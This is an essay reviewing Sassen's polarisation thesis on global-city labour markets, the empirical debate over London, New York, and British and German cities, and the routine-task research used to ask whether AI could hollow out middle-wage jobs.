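# Sassen's polarisation thesis as a model of how AI could divide the labour market

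## How Sassen explained the split in city labour markets

The sociologist Saskia Sassen set out her polarisation thesis in *The Global City* (1991), a study of New York, London and Tokyo. She argued that as services replaced manufacturing in very large cities, employment was growing in high-wage and low-wage occupations and shrinking in middle-wage ones, a pattern social scientists call polarisation. She also argued that women and migrants were filling the badly paid jobs.

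Artificial intelligence (AI) could conceivably produce the same pattern in a different way, by automating the routine office work that pays middling wages. But the comparison may fail, because AI can also do much of the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers, and in Sassen's account the growing number of such professionals creates many of the low-paid jobs. So each step in her mechanism matters, as well as the shape of the labour market that results.

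### Why business services gathered in a few cities

Sassen began her project by disputing the common 1980s view that digital technology had made place irrelevant and that a bank or a consultancy could now set up anywhere. She recalls this in *The Global City* (2018), a retrospective essay that shares the book's title, and sets out her answer as a series of hypotheses in another essay, BBVA OpenMind's *The global city*. When a company spreads its factories and branches over many countries, managing, financing and coordinating them gets harder. At some point headquarters start buying part of this work from specialist firms. In Sassen's example, a company that wants a small operation in Mongolia does better to buy 30 hours a year of Mongolian accounting and legal advice than to hire a full-time expert. The specialist firms then cluster, because their work is fast and uncertain and draws on many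 kinds of knowledge at once. By her count, New York, London and Tokyo together accounted for up to 60 or 70 per cent of the financial and other specialised services that firms bought across borders.

Producer services are services sold to firms. The usual examples are finance, law, accounting and consulting. Sassen also counts maintenance, security, storage and the cleaning of business premises in a footnote to *The global city*, an earlier essay for the Indian magazine *Seminar*. The category therefore includes work at both ends of the wage scale by definition, independently of any argument about polarisation.

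Sassen (2008), in *Two Stops in Today's New Global Geographies*, uses American national accounts and reports that the output of finance, insurance and real estate grew by 7.6 per cent a year between 1999 and 2003, against 4.1 per cent for the economy as a whole. The part of that output which went to other firms grew by 11.8 per cent a year. These figures measure output, not jobs, but they fit her claim that purchases by other firms drove demand for professionals.

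### How the middle thinned out

Factories had given large cities decently paid work for people with little schooling. *Testing a Global City Hypothesis* (Timberlake, Sanderson and colleagues, 2012) summarises Sassen's argument that the leading cities of rich countries lost these relatively well-paid jobs for low-skilled and semi-skilled workers when manufacturing moved away.

Sassen uses the term "downgrading" for what happened to the manufacturers that stayed, and distinguishes it from decline. A clothing firm that stays in New York has to compete with cheap imports and find premises in a city where banks can outbid it for space. It can survive by subcontracting to sweatshops or to people sewing at home. Unionised workshops lose ground and wages fall. This industrial work stays in the city but drops from the middle of the wage scale to the bottom, so a count of lost factory jobs would miss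 part of her argument.

Promotion ladders also disappeared. Big integrated companies used to have internal labour markets, in which people joined at a low grade, learned on the job and moved up through a long series of posts. Sassen argues that many firms now want highly specialised staff and basically unskilled staff, with less need for skills in between, and so have less reason to maintain such ladders. For someone who starts as a cleaner or a stock clerk, losing the chance of promotion may matter more than the starting wage.

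Offices also lost some of their middle-range jobs. Sassen writes that secretaries and supervisors held most of the jobs in the corporate towers of the 1960s. Later towers held experts of many kinds, and at one point the back room of the investment bank Goldman Sachs contained more than 100 physicists. She sums up the change by saying that the new economy "would need far fewer middle-range jobs than traditional corporations". Many people would now call this the missing middle, meaning the loss of middle-wage jobs open to people without a degree. That phrase is a general label, and there is no good reason to credit it to her.

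In the *Seminar* essay, Sassen says that the middle strata were still the majority of the population. In her view, though, the mass production and mass consumption that had made them grow after the war were gone. She also allows that large cities with more routine economies still need a modest middle class.

### Low-paid work inside the leading firms

Sassen argues that growth at the top creates jobs at the bottom through two channels. The first is the direct demand for workers who support professionals. She looked at everyone whose work goes into producing a bond issue or a legal opinion, including those people tend to forget. Professionals in the most advanced offices still need clerks, cleaners, guards and repair workers, as well as, in her words, "truckers to bring the software, but also the toilet paper".

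Sassen's best-known estimate comes from her research on New York and other cities, where she found that between 30 and 50 per cent of workers in the leading sectors were low-wage workers. She repeats it in a shorter essay, *The Other Workers in the Advanced Corporate Economy* (2009), and both times refers readers to the 2001 edition of her book for the data. This is a large share for industries with a reputation for good white-collar jobs. But the range is wide, and it covers only the leading sectors, which she says may not supply most of a city's jobs. The estimate is also better evidence that low-paid work is part of the advanced economy than that such work was growing, because a sector in which 40 per cent of workers are badly paid could have had 50 per cent ten years earlier.

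Sassen's evidence on job growth comes partly from the sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Rachel Dwyer, who compared new jobs in the United States in the 1960s and the 1990s. In the 1960s, new jobs were spread fairly evenly across the scale of job quality. In the 1990s, they were concentrated in the top and bottom fifths, with far fewer in the middle. This matches the pattern Sassen predicted, but the data cover the whole United States, so they cannot link the pattern to the special role of global cities. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the cities themselves followed it.

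The stock market crash of 1987 illustrates the direct channel. Newspapers wrote at length about bankers losing their jobs. Sassen notes that hardly anyone reported the unemployment that spread at the same time among secretaries and manual workers, or its concentration in the Dominican neighbourhoods of northern Manhattan, where many of Wall Street's janitors lived. That janitors lost their wages after share prices fell suggests that their jobs depended on finance.

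### The professional household without a "wife"

The other channel is professionals' spending. They eat in expensive restaurants, use hand laundries and buy from small shops, and Sassen points out that such businesses need more labour for what they sell than their cheaper equivalents do. A supermarket supplied by a distant factory employs few people per customer, and a union can organise them fairly easily. A gourmet food shop supplied by small local kitchens employs more, often through subcontractors. Sassen's 1985 list of the occupations involved, quoted by Timberlake and colleagues, runs from residential building attendants and housekeepers to dog-walkers. Demand for low-paid service workers that comes from the spending of high-paid households is a consumption spillover. Economists would need better data than Sassen had to estimate how many jobs it creates per professional.

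Sassen also applies the argument to the home. Finance and the professions were hiring more women, and professionals of both sexes wanted to live in the city because their hours were long. As a result, what Sassen calls "the professional household without a 'wife'" became more common. Nobody in such a household has time to do all the unpaid work that a wife once did, such as cooking and collecting the children, so the household hires a nanny and a cleaner.

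Sassen treats domestic help as a necessity rather than a luxury, because the leading firms need staff who can work late and travel at short notice, and those staff can do so only if their homes run "like clockwork". She therefore counts the households as part of the city's economic infrastructure and the domestic workers as the people who maintain it. Her evidence is mainly the behaviour of companies. Kelly Services, a large American staffing firm, added a home care division, and one au pair agency advertised directly to corporations, urging them to include childcare in their job offers. The sale of such services is a fair sign of demand, but it does not establish how many professional households buy them. The word "infrastructure" perhaps also overstates how much firms depend on this work, since a household whose income falls can dismiss its cleaner far more easily than a bank can do without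 electricity.

Low-paid workers' spending also sustains low-wage businesses, though on a smaller scale. They buy clothes from local sweatshops, ride in unlicensed cabs and leave their children with neighbours who run informal day care, because they cannot afford the standard alternatives.

### Casual and informal work

Sassen uses "casualisation" to mean a weakening of the tie between employer and worker. Firms use more part-time and temporary contracts and hire through agencies. She reports that service workers in the United States were twice as likely as the average worker to be part-time. The trend also reached some professionals, though she distinguishes a freelance specialist, who may have plenty of bargaining power, from an on-call cleaner, who has almost none.

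Informal work goes further and escapes regulation altogether. Sassen explains it by profits, whereas a common explanation was that migrants had brought it with them from poorer countries. Finance firms can earn what she calls superprofits, and firms that do so bid up the price of space and everything else a business needs. A furniture maker may have plenty of customers and still be unable to pay a commercial rent. It can move into a basement that breaks zoning or fire rules, or pass work to someone who already has. Sassen sees this as the poor firm's version of deregulation, in which small workshops evade the rules instead of getting them changed as banks did.

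### Why women and migrants fill the low-wage tier

The low-wage tier consists of poorly paid service jobs, such as cleaning, care, catering and retail, that usually offer little chance of promotion. Sassen argues that this tier grows because economic restructuring creates the openings, which migrants are well placed to take. She considers and rejects the alternative explanation that many people arrive who will work for little and employers create jobs for them. She concedes, however, that no precise measures exist to decide between the two. Later work has not quite settled the question either. Timberlake and colleagues compared 57 American urban areas and found some sign that a more central place in the global network widens income polarisation, but only where immigration is high.

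Part of Sassen's answer to the question "why women?" is that when a household without a "wife" starts to pay for childcare and cleaning, it mostly hires women for tasks that women used to do unpaid. Feminisation is the process by which women come to do most of a kind of work, often for low pay and with weak protection, and domestic service had gone through it long before the 1980s. Sassen adds migration to this explanation. She argues that in poorer countries, government debt, the spending cuts that lenders demanded and the loss of men's jobs left households looking for other ways to survive, such as sending a woman abroad to work. She admits that her evidence was "inadequate to prove the argument in its full detail".

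The other part of Sassen's explanation is power. Workers in booming industries have often organised and claimed a share of the profits. A migrant woman who cleans a trading floor works in a booming industry, but few people think of her as a finance worker, and her legal position may be insecure. Sassen argues that employers can therefore keep wages low even when demand for the work is high, contrary to what one would expect from a simple model of supply and demand. In a 1988 passage that Timberlake and colleagues quote, she says that an employer facing complaints from such workers can just fire them. She compares migrant women in rich cities to the women in offshore factories, whose low pay and distance had weakened unions at home.

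Recruitment keeps the pattern going. Once an employer has hired a few migrants, they tend to bring in and train others from their communities, which saves the employer the cost of doing so.

Workers in the badly paid tier that Sassen describes can still gain some power. After decades of effort, the Justice for Janitors campaign organised cleaners, most of them migrants, in several large American cities. Sassen sees its success as support for her model. Similar drives had failed in suburbs and ordinary middle-class districts, so she thinks the cleaners had leverage because of where they worked. She also cites research in which migrant women who earned a regular wage gained more say over money and decisions at home.

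### What polarisation looks like in numbers

The geographer Chris Hamnett (1994), in *Social Polarisation in Global Cities*, restated Sassen's claim as absolute growth at the top and bottom, with decline in the middle, for both occupations and incomes. Hamnett (2021), in *The changing social structure of global cities*, compares it with two rival accounts. In professionalisation, or upgrading, employment shifts mainly towards professional and managerial jobs, without matching growth at the bottom. In proletarianisation, employment grows mainly at the bottom. Oesch, Morris and Westenberger (2025), in *Polarised upgrading*, use their title term for an in-between case with strong growth at the top, decline in the middle and weaker growth at the bottom.

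A hypothetical city has 100 workers, 20 in high-wage jobs, 60 in middle-wage jobs and 20 in low-wage jobs. Ten of the middle-wage jobs then disappear, and ten new high-wage or low-wage jobs appear.

| | High-wage jobs | Middle-wage jobs | Low-wage jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Polarisation | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Professionalisation | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Proletarianisation | 20 | 50 | 30 |
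| Polarised upgrading | 28 | 50 | 22 |

The middle shrinks by the same amount in all four outcomes, so evidence that clerical or factory jobs are disappearing does not by itself show polarisation. One also has to know where the new jobs are, and the four outcomes are easiest to confuse at the bottom of the scale.

The confusion gets worse when the city grows. If the city expands to 120 workers, with 42 in high-wage jobs, 55 in middle-wage jobs and 23 in low-wage jobs, it has three more low-wage jobs than before. By Hamnett's restatement, which counts jobs, it has polarised. But the low-wage share of employment has fallen from 20 per cent to about 19, so a researcher who works with shares would be equally right to report professionalisation.

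Incomes can also polarise when occupations do not. Suppose the original 100 workers all keep their occupations, but five in middle-wage occupations win large bonuses and another five in such occupations have their hours cut until they earn no more than a cleaner. The numbers of low, middle and high earners change from 20, 60 and 20 to 25, 50 and 25, while the number of workers in each occupation stays the same. Casualisation could have this effect. Occupations can also polarise without incomes doing so, if jobs shift to the two ends but a high minimum wage lifts cleaners' pay almost to the level of clerks'.

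Inequality is different again, as Timberlake and colleagues point out. If the 20 best-paid workers double their earnings and nobody else's pay changes, inequality rises, but the groups at the top and the bottom do not grow. Sassen writes about all three, often in the same paragraph, and her critics and defenders disagree partly because they measure different ones.

### The terms needed for AI

Technology plays a modest part in Sassen's explanation. Telecommunications let firms scatter their operations, and she mentions in passing that many mid-level jobs could be automated, but she attributes the split mainly to how firms reorganised and to the spending of the people who benefited. Research on AI and jobs usually starts instead with the separate tasks that make up an occupation, and it uses different terms.

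A routine task, such as checking an invoice against an order, follows rules explicit enough for a programmer to write into a conventional program. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and an occupation with high exposure can lose many jobs or none. AI is a substitute for workers when it lowers demand for them and a complement when it raises demand. Expertise is scarce knowledge or skill that a task requires and that employers pay for.

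If a law firm's software can draft most contracts, the firm's lawyers are highly exposed. If cheaper contracts bring in enough new clients, the firm may hire more lawyers, making the software a complement. Otherwise, it may need fewer, making the software a substitute. On Sassen's model, demand for office cleaning and childcare would rise or fall with the number of lawyers.

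## Whether the cities Sassen described did polarise

Sassen's model has to hold for large cities before it can be applied to AI, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Almost everyone who has counted jobs since 1991 has found strong growth among professionals and managers. They disagree mostly about low-paid jobs, which grew in some cities and decades and declined in others.

### Hamnett's objection and Bruegel's reply

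Hamnett argued in 1994 that Sassen's claims did not apply to all global cities. He allowed that New York and Los Angeles might be polarising, possibly because very high immigration had accompanied large numbers of low-skilled, badly paid jobs. He thought professionalisation was dominant in other cities. His evidence was occupational data from the Randstad, the ring of Dutch cities that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam.

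The Randstad is a slightly awkward test of Sassen's thesis because a region with fewer factory jobs has fewer middle-income jobs to lose, whatever happens to low-paid work such as cleaning. Nørgaard (1996), in *Increased Polarisation or Professionalisation of the Occupational Structure*, cites Hamnett's own remark that restructuring went more slowly in the Netherlands, partly because the Randstad had always depended more on trade and services than on industry. London and New York, by contrast, each lost more than half their manufacturing jobs in about 20 years.

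But Nørgaard also found professionalisation in New York, using census figures from 1970 to 1990. So even the city that Hamnett had conceded to Sassen may not have polarised by occupation. Nørgaard puts little trust in such figures, however, because they make a city look more professional than it is. American employers use the title "manager" freely, partly in place of higher pay and partly because they do not have to pay managers for overtime. Many store clerks with limited responsibilities are therefore counted as managers. The figures also include very little informal work, which matters a good deal to Sassen.

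Hamnett (1996), in *Social Polarisation, Economic Restructuring and Welfare State Regimes*, then argued more broadly that polarisation was neither inevitable nor a direct product of economic restructuring, because welfare states independently influence both jobs and incomes. He reported that incomes in London were polarising while the occupational structure was becoming more professional.

Bruegel (1996), in *Gendering the Polarisation Debate*, replied in the same issue of the journal that Hamnett may have read too much upgrading into the data and had not dealt adequately with the polarisation of earnings. Her point about earnings is hard to dismiss because Sassen's thesis was always partly about pay, and a city's pay gaps can widen as Sassen predicted even while its job titles improve. Hamnett did not really deny this. In a later essay on London's housing market, he links professionalisation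 to growing inequality, as the earnings of the top group diverge from everyone else's.

The source of that gap may be narrower than Sassen supposed. *Global cities and income inequality* (2023), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, compares financial cities with the most similar non-financial ones. It attributes the cities' contribution to inequality more to their concentration of financiers than to their other work in coordinating the world economy. If so, a city that specialised in accounting would be less unequal than one that specialised in trading. But the paper is about very high pay and does not show how many low-paid workers, such as cleaners, a city employs.

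### Comparisons across many cities

Van Ham, Uesugi and colleagues (2020), in *Changing occupational structures and residential segregation in New York, London and Tokyo*, studied Sassen's three original cities using national census data from 1980 to 2010, sorting occupations into high-, middle- and low-income groups. In all three cities, the high-income share of the workforce rose and the low-income share fell.

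This result depends on how occupations were sorted into groups. If secretaries earned much less relative to other workers in 2010 than in 1980, they might belong in a different group. The journal's reviewers raised this, so the team looked for pay surveys for each city and period and did new analyses. The results hardly changed, as van Ham and colleagues recall in *Segregation in New York, London and Tokyo*, a short account of the project. These results are the clearest evidence against occupational polarisation in the cities Sassen chose. However, the number of low-paid jobs could have risen even as their share fell, and the team also saw hints that New York and Tokyo had begun to polarise in the most recent period.

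If a global role causes polarisation, cities with a bigger role should be more polarised. Timberlake and colleagues tested this on their 57 American urban areas, all with more than 750,000 people in 2000. They measured each city's centrality by how often it lay between other pairs of cities in the global air travel network. Scores ran from about 600 for Fresno to about 39,500 for New York. Their index of income polarisation was high when a city had large and fairly equal shares of its households in the richest and poorest fifths of the country. They built a similar index for high-skilled and low-skilled service jobs.

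Centrality had no detectable effect on occupational polarisation, even where immigration was high, though more central cities did have more overall inequality. Cities with a larger share of professionals also had a smaller share of poor households, which fits poorly with the idea that professionals generate a large low-wage sector. However, the polarisation index falls when one end of the distribution is much larger than the other, so a city with many poor households and even more rich ones can score low. The data also cover only a single year, so they cannot show whether a city's low-wage jobs were growing.

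In a 2021 review of 50 years of research on cities in rich and poor countries, Hamnett found professionalisation in most global cities and little evidence of proletarianisation. He called polarisation "a contingent outcome in certain cities at certain times". Studies collected by Oesch and colleagues found some polarisation in Hong Kong in the 1990s and in private firms in Stockholm between 2007 and 2019, but they found that Singapore professionalised between 1983 and 1996 while its middle class grew.

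In Europe the larger divide may be between regions. Morris and Oesch (2025) found strong upgrading around Paris, Milan, Madrid and London and much weaker upgrading in regions such as Lorraine, Sicily and the West Midlands. Many regions still have a smaller share of good jobs than the economic capitals had in 1992. *A Comparative Study of Socio-Economic Segregation in European Capital City-Regions*, which van Ham co-wrote, also reports a professionalising workforce across 16 capital regions, while income inequality was growing more slowly.

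### London, decade by decade

Researchers have studied London more closely than most cities, and their findings depend heavily on the period studied. There is good evidence of polarisation in the 1990s. Kaplanis (2007), in *The Geography of Employment Polarisation in Britain*, used a survey of employers that covered about 160,000 employees a year. He ranked 366 occupations by median hourly pay and measured how each one's share of employment changed between 1991 and 2001. In every British region, the best-paid and worst-paid occupations grew faster than those in the middle, and this U-shaped pattern was strongest in London. Across Britain, the share of employment rose by 73 per cent for managers in financial institutions and by 47 per cent for sales assistants.

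For 1975 to 1990, though, roughly the years Sassen was writing about, Kaplanis found some polarisation in Britain as a whole but none in London. On this evidence, London began to fit her thesis only in the decade after she published it.

Women's jobs account for much of the difference in polarisation between London and the rest of Britain in the 1990s. Women's employment polarised strongly in London but not to a statistically significant degree elsewhere in Britain, which fits Bruegel's view that gender relations lay behind the occupational trends. Kaplanis also checked whether low-paid part-time work explained the polarisation, and found that changes among full-time jobs drove most of it.

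Over the next decade, researchers argued about whether London's middle class was still expanding, as Hamnett had long held. Manley and Johnston (2014), in *London: A dividing city, 2001–11?*, compared the 2001 and 2011 censuses and found that the working class had not declined. Hamnett (2015) questioned some of their classifications but accepted that the middle class had stopped growing as a share of the population, though its numbers still rose. *Hollowing out* (2017), a note by the think tank Centre for London, described the city as more polarised than ten years earlier, with a dramatic fall in administrative and secretarial work.

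By the 2021 census the professional and managerial class was growing strongly again. Hamnett (2024), in *The changing social class structure of London, 2001–2021*, found that the self-employed, small employers and routine workers had also increased, in both number and share. He now describes London as undergoing both continued professionalisation and "asymmetric polarisation" (another name for polarised upgrading), a considerable change from his position in 1994. The dispute has continued in *Urban Studies*, where *The changing occupational class structure of London, 1981–2024* (2026) starts from the conflicting evidence.

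Whether a study finds polarisation can also depend on where it draws the city's boundary. *A tale of two cities* (Morris, 2025) mapped the jobs held by residents of London's 33 boroughs between 1991 and 2021. Inner London professionalised, as the share of residents in high-paying occupations rose by about 20 percentage points and the shares in middle- and low-paying ones fell markedly. Outer London polarised, with the high-paying share rising by only about 10 points and low-paying employment generally growing as well.

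Housing costs probably explain much of this contrast. Hamnett found that routine workers and the self-employed gained most in the mostly suburban boroughs, where housing costs less, and van Ham and colleagues found that low-income workers moved outwards in New York too. The census counts people where they live, so if an office cleaner moves from Hackney to Barking but keeps the same job, Inner London appears to upgrade and Outer London appears to polarise. Sassen's thesis concerns the jobs a city's economy creates, so figures for the whole city are the fairer test.

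### Ten British cities and ten German ones

Oesch and colleagues provide the fullest test, because they compare London with other large British cities and Britain with Germany. For England and Wales they used the censuses of 1991 and 2021. For Germany they used a 2 per cent sample of social security records from 1993 and 2021, with more than 500,000 people in each year. They sorted occupations into five classes:

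| Class | Average pay in Britain (national mean = 100) | Average pay in Germany (national mean = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals and managers | 140 | 143 |
| Associate professionals and technicians, such as nurses | 103 | 102 |
| Office clerks | 79 | 95 |
| Production workers | 76 | 85 |
| Service and sales workers | 60 | 68 |

In London, employment among professionals and managers rose by 133 per cent over the three decades, service and sales employment rose by 57 per cent, and clerical employment fell by almost 30 per cent. Jobs grew at both ends and a large group in between shrank, so London polarised by Hamnett's original definition, which is based on the number of jobs. However, service and sales workers did not increase their share of London's employment.

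This is because London's workforce as a whole was growing about as fast as its service and sales workers. Suppose a city starts with 1,000 workers, including 250 professionals and managers and 200 service and sales workers. At London's growth rates, the number of professionals and managers rises to about 583 and the number of service and sales workers to 314. If total employment grows by 60 per cent, to 1,600, the professional and managerial share rises from 25 to 36 per cent, while the service and sales share falls from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

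Other cities had different combinations:

| City | Growth in professional and managerial jobs | Growth in service and sales jobs | Change in the service and sales share |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 133% | 57% | No increase |
| Bristol | 103% | About 35 to 40% | No increase |
| Birmingham | 57% | 48% | Up 4 to 6 points |
| Munich | 110% | 15 to 25% | Down 2 points |
| Berlin | 105% | 15 to 25% | Down 2 points |
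| Leipzig | 56% | More than 25% | Up 2 points |

These figures are a problem for the consumption spillover, at least in its simplest form. The low-paid share grew in Birmingham, where professional employment rose fairly slowly, and fell in Munich and Berlin, where professional employment doubled. Absolute numbers fit Sassen's thesis better, since none of the other nine British cities added service jobs as fast as London. But London's professional employment grew more than twice as fast as Birmingham's, while its service employment grew only slightly faster. If professionals' spending were the main source of low-paid work, one would expect a much bigger difference in service employment growth. Carers, sales assistants and drivers are the largest occupations in the British service class, and poorer households need all of them too.

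A broad class can hide variation, since flight attendants and domestic helpers both count as service workers. Oesch and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with five pay groups, each with a fifth of national employment at the start. In all ten British cities, the top fifth grew most, the bottom fifth grew second most and the middle fifth shrank. London grew far more than Liverpool or Newcastle but had the same pattern. In Germany, the middle fifth stagnated, and in Berlin and Munich growth at the top far exceeded growth at the bottom.

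Polarised upgrading therefore describes large British cities well and German cities less well. It also fits Britain as a whole, so a city's global role can explain little of the pattern there. The United States may be different. Oesch and colleagues cite several studies in which larger American cities polarised more than smaller ones, and the economist David Autor, in *Work of the past, work of the future*, documents a rapid loss of middle-skill factory and office work among people without degrees in high-wage American cities.

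Sassen was right about growth at the top and, in most places, about decline in the middle. In large British cities, the number of low-paid jobs rose as she predicted, but their share of employment often did not. Evidence from outside the United States mostly goes against her claim that global cities are exceptional. These comparisons give only modest support to her claim that professionals' prosperity creates low-paid work, and the argument that AI will create cleaning and childcare jobs by making professionals richer depends on that claim.

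### Wage-setting, welfare and migration rules

German cities added fewer low-paid service jobs than British ones and kept more of their clerks. Clerical employment rose by 5 per cent in Germany and fell by 15 per cent in England and Wales. Offices in both countries adopted computers, so the automation of routine work alone cannot explain the difference.

Some of the contrast may come from the data. The German records leave out the self-employed, a group that grew in London. This probably matters little, because employees made up 83 per cent of the German labour force in 1993 and 82 per cent in 2021. A more serious gap is that the sample covers only jobs subject to social insurance contributions, so it probably misses many "mini-jobs", the small part-time jobs common in German cleaning and catering. The German figures also count people where they work and the British ones where they live,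 so an engineer who commutes into Munich is counted among Munich's professionals, while a banker who commutes into London from Surrey is not counted among London's.

Nørgaard describes how institutions could produce a real difference between countries. Where unions and minimum wages keep pay at the bottom fairly high, employers have more reason to automate low-paid tasks. Benefits also let people who have lost factory jobs stay out of work instead of taking any available job. Both effects reduce the number of low-paid jobs and can raise unemployment. In such a country the main divide may be between people with jobs and people without them, which a study that counts only the employed would miss. In the United States, by contrast, a former skilled factory worker often needs two low-paid jobs to keep the same standard of living.

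The pay figures are consistent with this explanation. German service and sales workers earned 68 per cent of the national mean and British ones 60 per cent, although the German data measure daily pay and the British data hourly pay. A legal minimum wage cannot by itself explain the difference, because Britain introduced one in 1999 and Germany only in 2015. Collective agreements more likely explain any German advantage before 2015.

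Welfare systems explain less than Hamnett hoped, at least when researchers sort them into a few types. Bruegel pointed out that the standard categories, from the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, do not help to explain why New York and London differ. One scheme that Nørgaard cites puts the United States and Britain in the same market-oriented group. Private employment in Stockholm polarised even though Sweden is the usual example of a generous welfare state. That result does not cover public-sector jobs, which could have made the polarisation less marked overall.

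Migration is the remaining possible explanation. Hamnett suggested it for New York and Los Angeles in 1994, and Kaplanis thought it might explain why London began to polarise in the 1990s, but neither tested it. Timberlake and colleagues did, and found that immigration made a difference only to their results for incomes. Migration may therefore have more effect on the pay of people at the bottom than on the number of jobs there.

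London's census figures cannot yet show the effect of stricter migration rules. Free movement between Britain and the European Union ended on 31 December 2020, according to the London Datastore, and the census took place less than three months later, during the pandemic. The government opened a visa route to care workers in February 2022, so even the new rules left some low-paid work open to migrants.

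Oesch and colleagues did not test whether institutions caused the difference between Britain and Germany. A comparison of two countries could hardly separate the possible causes, since these two differ in wage-setting, welfare and industry. Wage-setting seems the most plausible explanation for Germany's weaker growth in low-paid jobs, because it directly affects whether employers can afford to create them. Nobody yet knows how much of the difference it explains.

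## The view that AI repeats the pattern by removing routine office work

Computers were removing middle-wage office jobs for decades before AI could draft a letter, and that history is the best reason to expect AI to polarise employment too. In the 2000s, economists explained the decline in middle-wage jobs without relying on global cities or migration. In their account, cheap computers take over the routine tasks of clerks and factory workers, and many of the people who would have done those tasks end up in low-paid services. If AI is simply a better computer, it should polarise the labour market further.

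### What computers took over

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked what computers do that makes educated workers more useful. Most economists writing about technology in the 1990s thought that it favoured skilled workers over unskilled ones, but Autor, Levy and Murnane objected that this labelled the pattern without explaining it. They broke jobs down into tasks and asked which ones a machine could do by following explicit rules. A machine could add up a ledger this way. Quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell", they argued that it could not drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, because nobody could write down how people do these things.

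Computers took over tasks from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, among others, without having to copy the whole job. Cash machines, for example, took over much of a bank teller's work even though they could not verify a signature or chat with customers. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, new technology had created more paperwork and so more clerks. Computers also increased the amount of information that firms wanted to process, but machines could now do the processing.

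In the simplest version of the model, computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes, so no employer pays a worker more for a routine task than a computer would cost. As computing gets cheaper, pay for routine tasks falls with it, and workers move to tasks that computers cannot do.

To test this, Autor, Levy and Murnane combined official American descriptions of what each occupation requires with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task so that the average for 1960 was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the score for routine mental tasks, the kind clerks do, fell by 8.7 points, and the score for routine manual tasks fell by 4.3. The score for analytical tasks rose by 6.8 points, and the score for tasks such as managing and persuading people rose by 11.5. Routine work had increased in the 1960s. From the 1970s onwards, the industries that adopted computers fastest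 also moved furthest away from routine work. They had not done so in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that some older feature of those industries explains the result.

*Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, by the London School of Economics economists Goos and Manning (2004), linked the computerisation of routine work to polarisation by pointing out that routine jobs are mostly in the middle of the wage scale. Bookkeeping and skilled factory work require precision and were never the worst-paid jobs. Computers neither replaced cleaners' work nor helped with it. Filling shelves is also badly paid, but it takes hand-eye coordination, which almost everyone has and machines lacked. In American data for 1983, 63 per cent of workers in the middle third of the wage scale had occupations with above-average amounts of routine mental work, a higher share than in the top or bottom third.

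British employment changed in the way this predicts between the 1970s and the late 1990s. Employment grew substantially in the best-paid fifth of jobs and somewhat in the worst-paid tenth, while clerical and skilled factory jobs declined. Care assistants were among the fastest-growing occupations. Goos and Manning (2007) calculate that this shift can explain half of the widening pay gap between high earners and the median worker, and a third of the gap between the median worker and low earners.

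One of their results does not fit the theory. If demand for low-paid workers was rising relative to demand for clerks, low-paid workers' pay should have risen relative to clerks' pay, but it fell. Sassen's account explains this result better because it attributes cleaners' low pay to their lack of power rather than to weak demand.

Between 1993 and 2006, the middle-wage share of employment fell in all 16 European Union countries compared in Autor's *The Polarization of Job Opportunities in the U.S. Labor Market*. The high-wage share rose in 13 of them and the low-wage share rose in 11. In the United States, however, polarisation started later than Sassen's book might suggest. During the 1980s, the better paid an occupation was, the faster its share of employment tended to grow, a pattern known as upgrading. Low-wage jobs began to gain share in the 1990s and grew fastest of all between 1999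 and 2007.

### Why former clerks end up in services

A shrinking middle does not by itself explain why low-paid jobs should multiply, since people who lose office work could retrain or stop working. Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, which appeared in its final form in 2013, offer a model that connects the two. It works as follows:

1. Graduates do abstract work, such as analysis and management. People without degrees can do either routine tasks or manual service work, such as cleaning and care.
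2. Computing gets cheaper every year. Firms buy more of it, which replaces routine workers and makes graduates more productive.
3. Pay for routine tasks therefore falls relative to pay for service work.
4. People without degrees start to leave routine work for services. Those who are least good at routine work go first, because they give up least by leaving.
5. Employment therefore polarises, provided that consumers want the extra services.

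The proviso matters because cleaners' wages could fall if many former clerks took cleaning jobs. In the model, "goods" means everything that service workers do not produce, so it includes insurance policies as well as furniture. As computers make goods cheaper, households have money left over. They will spend some of it on services if goods are a poor replacement for them, as a cheaper television is for a haircut or for someone to look after an elderly parent. If people were happy to buy more goods instead, demand for services would not keep up with the supply of workers.

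In symbols, workers without degrees all end up in services in the long run if

1/σ > (β − μ)/β

Here σ measures how readily consumers swap services for goods when prices change, β is the weight of routine tasks in producing goods, and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily computers replace the people who do those tasks. If β is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.4, and the condition holds as long as σ is below 2.5. If σ is 1 or less, it holds whatever the values of β and μ. Better computers, meaning a higher μ, also make the condition easier to satisfy.

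Service workers' pay keeps pace with graduates' pay only if σ is 1 or lower. When σ is above 1, service jobs can multiply while their pay falls further behind. The model also assumes that computers do not perform service work. For the pattern to repeat, the same would have to be true of AI and robots.

Autor and Dorn tested the model on 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people live and work. Between 1980 and 2005 the share of American working hours spent in low-skilled service occupations rose by about 30 per cent, after three decades without sustained growth. As the model predicts, this growth was strongest where there was most routine work for computers to replace. For every 10 extra percentage points of routine employment at the start of a decade, the share of non-graduates' hours spent in service jobs rose by roughly one point more over the decade. Zones with more routine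 work also adopted computers faster and attracted more graduates, and pay in them grew more at the top and bottom of the scale than in the middle. The link to service jobs remained when Autor and Dorn used each zone's mix of industries in 1950 to predict its later share of routine work, so a recent local boom is unlikely to have produced it.

One point per decade is a modest effect, and a comparison between places cannot show how much of the national increase computers caused. A growing number of elderly people, for example, would raise demand for care workers nearly everywhere.

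In the article that documents the losses of people without degrees in high-wage cities, Autor reports that nationally 43 per cent of them had middle-skill jobs in 1980 and only 29 per cent did almost four decades later. Their share in high-skill jobs rose only from about 15 to 17 per cent, so nearly all the movement was into low-skill jobs. Graduates who left middle-skill work moved in equal numbers into high-skill and low-skill jobs. Clerical work had once made large cities unusually good places for people without degrees. In 1980 the share of them in office jobs was at least 15 percentage points higher in the most densely populated areas than in the least dense, but by 2015 that gap had almost disappeared.

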